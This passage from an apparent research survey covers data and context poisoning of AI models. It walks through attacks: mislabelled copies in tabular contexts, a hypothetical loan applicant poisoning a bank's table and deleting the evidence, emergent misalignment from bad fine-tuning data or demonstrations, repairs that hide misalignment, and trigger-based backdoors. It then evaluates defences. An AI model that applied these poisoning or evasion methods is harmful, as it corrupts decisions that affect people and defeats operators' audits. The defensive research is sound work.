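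His experiments suggest that an attacker would have to write very little. One mislabelled copy of a table row reversed, on average, 53% of the correct predictions of TabICLv2 and 65% of those of TabPFN-3.5, the two tabular foundation models he tested. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. When he fitted a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to a table with one mislabelled copy, 98.7% of its correct predictions changed.

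So the same few rows can work through either route, and the main difference is timing. The hypothetical timeline below follows a loan applicant who can also enter past cases in a bank's table. It compares a bank that uses a tabular foundation model with a live context to one that fits a new random forest to the current table every Sunday night.

| Time | Live context | Random forest fitted weekly |
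|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The applicant enters three copies of the application, marked as loans that customers repaid | The applicant enters the same rows |
| Monday, 9:05 | The applicant applies, and the model reads the copies and recommends approval | The bank still uses last Sunday's model, so the applicant waits |
| Monday, 9:10 | The applicant deletes the copies, and the next prediction uses a clean table | The copies have to stay in the table |
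| Sunday night | Nothing changes | The bank fits a new model to the poisoned table |
| Second Monday | Nothing changes | The applicant gets approval and deletes the copies, but the fitted model keeps their effect |
| Second Sunday night | Nothing changes | The bank fits another model to the clean table, and the effect ends |
| Audit a month later | The table and the model look normal | The current table and model look normal, but an archived model or copy of the training data may show the attack |
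| Clean-up | The bank reviews the loan | The bank reviews the loan and every other decision from the week when it used the poisoned model |

An auditor who reran the application at the first bank would probably get a rejection. That would be suspicious but not conclusive, because other employees have also changed the table since then. To explain the approval, the auditor would need to know which rows the model read at 9:05.

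At the second bank, the attacker had to leave the copies in the table for a week, where someone might have noticed them. Alparslan adds that organisations typically compile, check and keep versions of their training data, so a record is more likely to survive. The fitted model can also serve as evidence, because an auditor can still test how it treats the application.

The weekly model needed no special repair because the bank discarded it and trained a new one from scratch. Developers usually don't do this with a language model. They train the existing weights further, and other companies may build their own models on the same weights. Deleting the original poisoned data then has no effect on any of these models.

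Pretraining data from a Wikipedia snapshot can contain malicious edits that editors reversed soon after it was taken. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that the snapshot edits described in section 2 could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, so these edits alone could poison up to about 0.27% of that data.

A frozen context has some of the same disadvantages. If the operator copied the table before the attacker deleted the poisoned rows, the copy will keep affecting predictions until the operator replaces it. But unlike a set of weights, the copy contains the poisoned rows in readable form, so an auditor can find them and the operator can remove them without any training.

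### Harmful behaviour outside the poisoned task

Targeted poison often has little effect outside its target. In Alparslan's experiments, the average AUC on other rows changed by at most 0.001. AUC is 1 when a model ranks every positive case above every negative one. The content planted in *PoisonForge* also rarely appeared in other tasks (section 6).

Betley and colleagues found a much wider effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a quick way to make money.

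Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice. They made sets of 6,000 wrong answers in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted similarly, so safety training seems to have given little protection.

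Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can produce high rates of misaligned answers on others. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on bad advice answered 168 questions from outside their training subject, eight times each. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model.

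An attacker would need to control much of the fine-tuning data to get this result. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) or 75% of the code answers (4,500 examples) were incorrect. They caution that these figures aren't a lower limit. An internal feature linked to misalignment became more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, even though the model's answers still looked normal.

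The broad effect was also easy to reverse. After GPT-4o had trained on insecure code, 35 steps of training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. A developer who checked only for misaligned answers could therefore think the model was repaired while some effects of the poisoned data remained.

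Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which attempted repairs hid the misalignment instead of removing it. The repaired models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when the context contained certain cues. A context can therefore trigger a problem that remains in the weights.

In work first posted in 2025, Afonin and colleagues tried to produce the same effect with examples in a prompt. According to Liu and colleagues, Afonin's team found that narrow harmful examples could make a model misbehave on unrelated questions without changing its weights. They explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found a stronger effect when the model was instructed to prioritize the context.

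Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled version. They gave Gemini eight harmful answers on finance or sports, either as demonstrations of how an assistant responds or as documents to consult, and then asked it 64 broader questions. They repeated this with ten different sets of eight answers. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% with documents, and was higher with demonstrations by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports.

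Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so part of this rise might have come from advice on the same subject. The researchers therefore also looked at 35 questions without this overlap. Demonstrations still produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time for finance and 31.4% for sports, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for documents.

The effect was absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 10.9 points for finance. Several open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. More examples didn't always strengthen the effect in Gemini. For finance, it was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as refusals increased. The replication therefore supports the claim that the effect occurs only in some models and with some prompt designs, which is narrower than the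 original title, *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, might suggest.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether it matters who appears to have written the harmful answers. Asked to continue in the same way, Grok did so in 35.2% of cases for finance when the answers appeared as its own earlier replies, but in less than 2% when they appeared as tool output. Gemini continued the pattern in both settings. An agent memory that replays the agent's past replies may therefore spread bad behaviour more easily than one that stores the same text as outside information.

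The effect spread much less in their retrieval experiment, in which only some of the documents were harmful. Asking the model to continue the pattern raised misalignment on the broad finance questions from 0 to 4.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Other researchers have found that long runs of harmful dialogues in a prompt can overcome a model's refusals, but they mostly measured answers to harmful requests, not behaviour on unrelated harmless questions.

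Eight examples in a prompt appeared to have about the same effect as thousands in fine-tuning, but the experiments used different models, questions and scoring rules. Domingues and colleagues criticise the whole field because many studies use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, and the reported rate depends on those questions, on the model that judges the answers and on the cut-off for "misaligned". A model can also give bad answers because fine-tuning has made it less capable.

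Models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour can also misbehave in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues found this when they tested eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, using 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content. The effect itself doesn't seem to come from how it was measured, because misalignment was close to zero when they fine-tuned models on the same requests with harmless answers.

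The damage from fine-tuning spreads widely but tends to be weaker on questions less similar to the fine-tuning data, so calling the affected questions "unrelated" is imprecise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's hidden states. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a question's distance from the data and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answer averaged −0.73. A developer could therefore estimate in advance where the damage will be worst.

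This finding bears on a dispute about why the damage spreads. Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning strengthens a "toxic persona" the model learned in pretraining, perhaps from the speech of fictional villains. They found that increasing one internal feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and that reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues object that no single direction in the hidden states accounts for every case. In Olmo 3.1, bad medical and financial advice produced very similar directions, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had almost nothing in common. Both groups could be partly right if different datasets strengthen different personas.

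Li and colleagues also prompted models to adopt a harmful persona and found no relation between distance and harmfulness. Fine-tuning and prompting may therefore spread misbehaviour in different ways, even when the overall rates look alike. But they tested persona prompts, so the result might not hold for harmful demonstrations.

The form of the examples matters in both training and the prompt. Li and colleagues changed the format of fine-tuning data between advice and code while keeping the content, and the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In the prompt, harmful answers had a strong effect when presented as demonstrations and almost none when presented as documents. An attacker who wants broad misbehaviour therefore needs harmful content in a form that the model will treat as a pattern for its own answers.

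### From the context into the weights

A poisoned conversation can become training-time poison if a company later trains on it (section 2). The saved conversation may contain only the user's question and the bad answer, without the demonstration or document that caused it.

Wang and colleagues' experiment provides evidence about the last step of this route. They prompted GPT-4o to give the wrong answers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those answers. Misbehaviour that began as a response to a prompt entered the weights and appeared without the prompt. They suggest one could describe this as "distilling misalignment" from the prompt into the model.

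The experiment doesn't measure the whole route from a poisoned context to a poisoned model in a working product. The researchers chose 6,000 wrong answers, whereas a company's records would contain mostly normal answers and might pass through a filter. Tay went through the whole process in public, but the episode doesn't show how often this happens.

By the earlier numbers, one poisoned demonstration in a pool of 1,000 appears in 0.5% of requests. If the company trains on 1,000 saved conversations chosen at random, about five will come from poisoned prompts, and not all of those will have wrong answers. That share is far below the one that produced broad misalignment in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The number of conversations is closer to the ten examples that taught models to insert chosen content in *PoisonForge*, provided the wrong answers share the same content.

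A backdoor in the prompt could make the transfer more efficient. Suppose a spam filter's prompt contains poisoned demonstrations, and an attacker repeatedly sends it spam containing the trigger sentence, which it labels "not spam". If the company saves the messages and labels without the demonstrations, it gets mislabelled training examples that all contain the trigger. The next model could learn the backdoor from them even if the company has since replaced every demonstration.

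## Detecting poison and limiting its effect

A defender can look for poison before a model reads it, or design the system so that a small amount of poison cannot change the answer. Both approaches are possible for training data and for contexts, but the defender has different amounts of data, time and information in each case.

### What a defender can examine

The 13-billion-parameter model in section 6, which 250 documents were enough to poison, was trained on about 260 billion tokens. Reading that text at 250 words a minute without a break would take a person roughly 1,500 years, so developers have to leave most of the checking to programs. These programs can run for weeks before training starts and compare each document with millions of others.

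A person can read five labelled film reviews in half a minute, but the time available to check them depends on how the operator builds the context. If every request uses the same template, the operator can have its demonstrations checked once, before launch. A pool of demonstrations that rarely changes can also be examined offline, like a small training set. If the context comes from a live table or the open web, the poison may be only minutes old, and a program has to find it between the request and the answer.

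A small context also gives the checker little to compare. Suppose four demonstrations in a balanced two-class prompt end with the same odd sentence, and all four are labeled "negative". If the sentence had nothing to do with the labels, all four would have the same label one time in eight. For 50 training examples containing the sentence, the chance would be about one in 560 trillion.

Someone who checks a context at prediction time knows the query, unlike a developer who checks training data. Knowing the query helps most against an attack that targets a single case.

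### Filtering and rewriting demonstrations

He et al. tried two simple defences against their attack on the wording of demonstrations, one of which was a perplexity filter that rejects text a language model predicts poorly. On film reviews, the average perplexity score was 5.5 for clean text, 6.7 after word replacement, 7.5 after character changes and 7.8 with appended tokens.

We can estimate how many poisoned reviews a filter would catch from these averages if we assume that the paper's ± figures give the spread between reviews and that the scores follow a bell curve. A filter that rejects 5% of clean reviews would then catch about 63% of poisoned reviews with appended tokens but only 16% of those with replaced words. False alarms do little harm in a demonstration pool, since an operator who loses 50 good examples out of 1,000 still has plenty. They do more harm in retrieval, where a rejected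 page may be the only one with the answer.

The other defence is paraphrasing. GPT-4 rewrote the demonstrations, and Llama 2 7B then classified new texts using the rewritten versions. The table shows Llama 2's accuracy in percent before and after paraphrasing. Every demonstration was poisoned except in the clean column.

| Task | Clean | Random labels | Word replacements | Character changes | Appended tokens |
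|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 88.6 → 83.1 | 82.1 → 85.4 | 18.5 → 52.1 | 26.8 → 60.2 | 20.4 → 80.2 |
| Grammatical or not | 63.8 → 65.2 | 55.5 → 53.9 | 15.3 → 36.5 | 22.7 → 50.6 | 13.6 → 58.5 |
| Sentiment of poetry | 62.9 → 63.7 | 51.4 → 52.1 | 18.1 → 34.3 | 23.3 → 43.7 | 17.2 → 55.2 |
| Emotion of tweets | 73.1 → 75.5 | 43.6 → 48.2 | 11.9 → 40.7 | 17.5 → 48.3 | 12.7 → 66.8 |
| News topics | 73.2 → 70.6 | 57.0 → 55.7 | 13.6 → 38.2 | 19.4 → 47.2 | 11.9 → 64.3 |

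Paraphrasing removed most of the damage from appended tokens, leaving accuracy an average of about 7 points lower than with paraphrased clean examples. Replaced words still lowered accuracy by about 31 points, and on film reviews it was 52.1%, hardly better than guessing. A paraphraser drops stray tokens because they add nothing to the meaning, but it tends to keep a wrong word that is part of the sentence. It also doesn't change the labels, so it did little for examples with random labels.

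A defender who can use GPT-4 to paraphrase could also use it to classify. Even with the word replacements in its prompt, GPT-4 classified 81.5% of film reviews correctly, far more than Llama 2 did after paraphrasing. Those replacements targeted Llama 2, so poison built against GPT-4 might harm it more. One advantage of paraphrasing a fixed pool is that the operator pays for it only once.

In the published version of the paper, He, Xu and colleagues (2025) also tried grammar and spelling tools on the film reviews. Grammarly found an error rate of 4.9 on clean text and 5.0 after word replacement, but 10.3 after character changes and 12.0 with appended tokens. The word replacement result supports the paper's conclusion that the attack can get past such tools, but the other two kinds of edit more than doubled the error rate. An automatic typo corrector raised accuracy under character changes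 only from 26.8% to 35.8%.

None of these tests involved an attacker who knew the defence. Such an attacker could accept only edits with low perplexity, or paraphrase each candidate edit and keep those that still disturb the model. The results therefore show how well the defences work against an unprepared attacker. Word replacement got past most of them even without being adjusted to do so.

### Checking a table for copies of the query

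To detect poison in a table, Alparslan searches the context before each prediction for rows that match the query in every feature. This check found all of his mislabelled copies of the query, whether there was one or five. It needs no model or threshold.

The same search would be much less useful before training, when a single mislabelled copy may match nothing else in the table. Three copies would match one another, so an offline search could find them.

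Unpoisoned tables also contain duplicates, so the check raised false alarms on 2% of their rows on average. The rate was almost zero on 19 of the 30 datasets he used, but 9% on one about spam, 19% on one about wine and 29% on one about mammography. If one prediction in 10,000 were under attack, an operator would see roughly 200 false alarms for each real one. Alparslan therefore treats an alarm as a reason to look at the prediction, not as proof of an attack.

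The operator could reduce this work by ignoring duplicates unless their labels disagree. But only 17 of the 1,480 target rows had a genuine duplicate in the clean context. For nearly all the others, the copies would carry only the attacker's label, so the operator would ignore them.

The operator could instead delete every match automatically, but this would discard useful evidence. In Alparslan's experiments, inserting one copy with the true label corrected on average 79% of TabICLv2's mistakes and 84% of TabPFN-3.5's. A more careful program would predict with and without the matching rows and send a case to a person only if the two predictions differed.

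An attacker who knew about the check could avoid it by changing one feature slightly. Alparslan points this out but does not test near-copies. To catch them, the operator would have to decide how close counts as suspicious, and a looser rule would match more legitimate rows.

His measurements suggest a check that wouldn't need an exact match. TabPFN-3.5 predicts by a weighted vote over the labels of the context rows, so a program can read how much each row contributed. When a single mislabelled copy reversed a prediction, it held 31% of the weight on average and was the heaviest row in 83% of cases. It also raised the combined weight of genuine rows of the wrong class from 11% to 45%. A program could remove any unusually heavy row and predict again, which might undo both effects.

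Nobody has shown that this would work as a defence. A genuine near neighbour can also carry a lot of weight, and three poisoned copies split the weight between them. TabICLv2 has no comparable vote to inspect, because the poisoned copy changes the query row's internal representation before the model makes its prediction.

### Access, records and delay

Because a check can miss poison, Alparslan argues that operators also need access control and traceability. Access control means that people who don't record cases can read the table but not write to it. The same limits should apply to the programs that assemble the context, since anyone who can change those programs can choose which rows the model reads.

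This cannot exclude the loan applicant in section 7, whose job includes recording past cases. The bank could ensure that nobody can both submit an application and record outcomes. It could also require a second person to confirm each outcome before the row enters the context.

Traceability means keeping a record of which rows the model read for each prediction, where they came from and which version of the program selected them. An auditor could then find the applicant's copies even after they were deleted. Alparslan adds that such a record may deter attackers who know about it. A service that made 10,000 predictions a day from contexts of 2,400 rows would log 24 million rows a day if it saved every context in full. Saving each change to the table once and noting the table's version beside each prediction would take less storage.

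An operator could also delay new rows by a day before they enter the context. This would give slower checks time to run, and the applicant's copies would have to stay in the table overnight. The model would then work with slightly old data, which would probably be less of a problem for a loan service than for a fraud detector. An attacker who knew about the delay couldn't avoid it, but a patient one could wait it out.

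### Patterns that poisoned examples share

A developer with a large training set can look for groups of examples that resemble one another in an unusual way. Tran, Li and Madry proposed a well-known method of this kind, called spectral signatures, in 2018. The developer

1. trains a network on the suspect data;
2. takes all examples with the same label and records the network's internal vector for each;
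3. subtracts the average vector and finds the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most;
4. removes the examples that lie furthest out in that direction and trains again.

The method works when a trigger adds a similar component to the vector of every example that contains it. One such example looks like an ordinary outlier, but hundreds of them increase the variance of the data in one direction.

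A rough calculation shows why this requires many examples. Let n be the number of vectors, d their length and p the poisoned share. Let s be the distance between the averages of the poisoned and clean vectors, and σ the ordinary variation in each direction. If clean vectors vary equally in all directions, a standard result about large random datasets implies that the main direction reveals the poison only if

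p × (1 − p) × (s/σ)² > √(d/n).

Llama 2 7B's internal vectors have 4,096 dimensions. The shift s would have to exceed about 13σ with one poisoned demonstration among five, but only 2.4σ with 1,000 poisoned examples among 5,000, which is the same share. The formula is unreliable for a sample as small as five, and real vectors don't vary equally in all directions, but the difference is large.

More data helps the defender only if the number of poisoned examples grows with it, and backdoors can work with a nearly constant number (section 6). With 250 poisoned examples among 5,000, the formula gives a minimum shift of about 4.4σ. With the same 250 among 500,000, the minimum is 13σ again, so the poison would be about as hard to detect as one bad demonstration in five. Pretraining text poses a further problem because its documents have no class labels to group them by.

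The original work on spectral signatures did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could try to design poison whose vectors overlap with the clean ones, or use several triggers so that no single direction stands out.

### Voting over separate groups

A defender can limit how much influence each example has without finding the poison. Levine and Feizi do this for training data by splitting it into disjoint parts and training a separate model on each. The models then vote on every query. A poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, however extreme it is.

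The same idea works for a prompt. Suppose an operator divides 50 demonstrations into ten groups of five. The model classifies the new review ten times, each time with a different group, and when all ten groups are clean, the vote is 8 to 2 for "negative".

| Poisoned demonstrations | Worst possible vote, negative to positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 2 |
| 1 | 7 to 3 |
| 2 | 6 to 4 |
| 3 | 5 to 5 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 |

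Each poisoned demonstration can move one vote from the leading answer to the other, so the lead shrinks by at most two. If the lead in the clean vote is m, the answer stays the same as long as fewer than m/2 demonstrations are poisoned. Two poisoned demonstrations therefore cannot overturn this result, and three can at most tie it. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the query, the groups and the model's weights, so it does not need to be tested against cleverer attackers.

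The operator sees only the vote after any attack, but can work backwards from it to put a limit on what the clean vote could have been. If the observed vote is 8 to 2 and at most two demonstrations are poisoned, the clean vote must have been at least 6 to 4 for the same answer. The poison therefore didn't change the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

The guarantee depends on how the program forms the groups. If it fills them in order from a list, an attacker who inserts one example near the top can push later examples into different groups and change many votes. The program therefore needs to assign each example to a group independently of the other examples. If it chooses the group based on the example's text, editing an example can move it from one group to another, so one edit may change two votes.

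The number of groups limits how many poisoned demonstrations the vote can withstand. Even a unanimous vote of ten groups is safe against only four, since five could tie it, and an 8 to 2 vote is safe against only two. If the operator draws 50 demonstrations from a large pool in which 1% are poisoned, a prompt contains more than two poisoned ones only 1.4% of the time. If 10% of the pool is poisoned, this happens 89% of the time, so the guarantee for an 8 to 2 vote usually doesn't apply.

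The attacks on tables in earlier sections used so few poisoned rows that voting could be a defence. Three mislabelled copies cannot overturn a unanimous vote of seven groups, each with about 340 rows from a context of 2,400. Withstanding the ten triggered rows among 2,000 rows of network traffic would require 21 groups of about 95 rows. Tests are needed to show whether tabular models would still be accurate and unanimous with so few rows.

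Smaller groups tolerate more poison, but each gives the model less to learn from. Suppose that each of ten groups gives the right answer 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. On 68% of queries, the right answer then gets at least eight votes, enough to withstand two poisoned demonstrations. If each group is right only 60% of the time, this falls to 17%. Real groups share the same model and tend to make the same mistakes, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the protection weakens as accuracy falls.

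If the training data is split into ten parts, the developer has to train and store ten models and run all of them on every query. Training them may take about as much computation in total as training one model, because each model goes through only a tenth of the data. But a language model pretrained on a tenth of the text would be much weaker.

A prompt defence needs no training and stores one model, but it also makes ten predictions per query. If each demonstration takes 20 tokens, and the instruction and query together take 65, one prompt with all 50 demonstrations has 1,065 tokens. Ten prompts with five demonstrations each have 1,650 in total, about 55% more. They can run at the same time, so the user need not wait much longer.

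Voting protects only against poison in the data that the operator splits. If someone has planted a backdoor in the weights, all ten prompts go to the same poisoned model, and a trigger in the query can change every vote. Likewise, ten models fine-tuned from one poisoned base model may share its backdoor. Voting failed against BadChain (section 5) because every attempt used the same poisoned demonstrations, leaving no clean group to outvote them.

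RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, applies the idea to retrieved documents. The model answers from each passage separately, and a program combines the answers. For free-text answers, the program can keep only the keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers, then have the model write a reply from them.

Taking a vote among answers drawn from separate groups of passages works when several independent passages contain the answer. If ten passages mention a museum but only one gives its opening days, the genuine passage and one false page get one vote each. A question that needs facts from two passages is also hard, because no single group contains both. Access control or a check on the source may be more useful in such cases.

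### Learners trained to expect poison

A model can also learn to rely less on unusual examples. Anwar and colleagues trained the regression transformers of section 3 on poisoned prompts, keeping the true answer as the target. For each prompt, they took five gradient steps to find poison that worked against the model's current weights, then updated the weights. Each update therefore takes roughly six times as much computation as in ordinary training.

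With 40 examples in each prompt, training on prompts with three poisoned examples gave considerable protection against attacks that poisoned seven. The improvement was greatest when the poison changed features. Training against changed labels gave only modest protection against changed features, and vice versa.

The researchers got similar results whether they trained a model on poisoned prompts from the start, for 500,000 steps, or trained an ordinary model on them for an additional 100,000 steps. A developer could therefore harden an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Accuracy on clean prompts barely fell after training against altered features, and fell moderately after training against altered labels.

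The test attacks used the defended model's weights, so the attacker had full knowledge of the model. But the attacks relied on gradient search, and a failed gradient search is only weak evidence that no poison exists (section 3). Linear regression is also much simpler than the tasks language models perform.

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a model to make repeated choices. The model uses a record of its past actions and their rewards to choose the next action, without changing its weights. In the simplest test, it chose among five options 500 times. Each option had an average reward between 0 and 1, and an attacker altered the recorded reward in 40% of the steps.

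The AT-DPT method trains the model together with 200 attackers, one for each practice task. The attackers learn which changes to the record lower the model's true reward, while the model learns to use the altered record to pick the best option. The table gives the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

| Learner | Attacker trained against this learner | Random shifts in rewards | No attack |
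|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| The same model without attack training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| A standard method adapted to resist false rewards | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT did far better than the other three against attackers that had learned to harm them. But under random shifts it did slightly worse than they did, and worse than it had against the attackers trained against it. This suggests that its training prepared it for a certain kind of poison rather than for bad data in general.

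How well AT-DPT resists poisoning depends on the attacker used in training. The attackers in the table add a fixed amount to the reward of each option. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained attackers that adjust the poison based on the model's past choices. Against these, AT-DPT's regret rose to 88.1, not far below the 97.9 of the model without attack training. When they trained AT-DPT against this stronger kind of attacker, its regret fell to 37.1.

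The stronger training raised regret from 13.8 to 21.3 without an attack, and from 22.8 to 38.0 under the simpler attackers. The second increase is two thirds, though the paper calls the difference "quite small". In a small maze, the original form of attack training also reduced the average reward without an attack from 306.8 to 267.4.

These attackers knew the defence in the sense that they had trained against AT-DPT, but the researchers tested each one on a copy trained from a different random seed. An attacker with access to the exact model might do more damage, because attacks on large regression transformers transferred poorly between seeds. However, a fixed shift in rewards is much cruder than the poison used in those attacks, and may transfer better.

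The method also needs someone to supply the right action during training, which is easy in a simulation with known rewards but much harder for an agent that works with web pages. When the second-best option replaced the right action 30% of the time, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that AT-DPT behaves like a Bayesian learner that allows for corruption. In the film-review example of section 3, this would mean assigning a higher probability to labels being wrong. Such a learner learns true patterns more slowly, which would help explain AT-DPT's higher regret when there is no attack.

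### Defences that change the context

A defender who controls the context can put helpful examples in it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) does this to defend against evasion attacks, which alter only the query row. The defence gradually replaces context rows with slightly altered versions chosen to be difficult for the model. This gives the model examples of the kinds of changes an attacker might make, without changing its weights.

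On a dataset of credit applications, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. It worked better than fine-tuning the model's weights on attacked rows. A conventional neural network with similar training reached 81.5%, so the tabular foundation model was still much easier to fool. Accuracy here covers only rows whose true label is positive, so a context that simply made the model answer "positive" more often would also raise it.

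Djilani and colleagues gave their attacker access to the weights and the context and allowed larger changes than the defence was designed to handle. This is a demanding test of evasion, but it provides no evidence about context poisoning because they assumed that nobody could corrupt the context. An attacker with write access to the context could remove the protective rows or add mislabelled ones.

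A defence against one attack can make another easier. According to Djilani and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found that retrieving similar demonstrations can protect a language model against altered queries but may make it more vulnerable to altered demonstrations. That makes sense, since retrieval also favours false examples that resemble the query (section 2).

In *ICLShield*, Ren et al. propose adding clean demonstrations to the prompt to counter those with hidden triggers. They derive an upper limit on the backdoor's effect. This limit depends mainly on how much more weight the model gives to the backdoor than to the real task. The defence uses confidence and similarity scores to choose clean examples that shift weight towards the task. Across several models and tasks, it outperformed existing defences by an average of 26 percentage points, and it also worked on GPT-4.

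This result fits poorly with the rule proposed in section 6, that clean examples compete with a backdoor only if they contain its trigger. One possible explanation is that extra demonstrations in a prompt take attention away from the poisoned ones, an exception section 6 already allowed for. Another is that clean examples make the real task more probable, which would matter most in an attack like ICLAttack, where the trigger and the true sentiment both fit the poisoned labels.

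The defence needs some demonstrations that the attacker hasn't touched. An operator with plenty of these could leave out the suspect ones, so the defence is most useful to someone who has a few trusted demonstrations and many of uncertain origin. The abstract of Ren et al. doesn't mention a test against an attacker who knew how the defence selects demonstrations. Such an attacker might write poisoned ones that score well on confidence and similarity, and the defence would then put them into the prompt.
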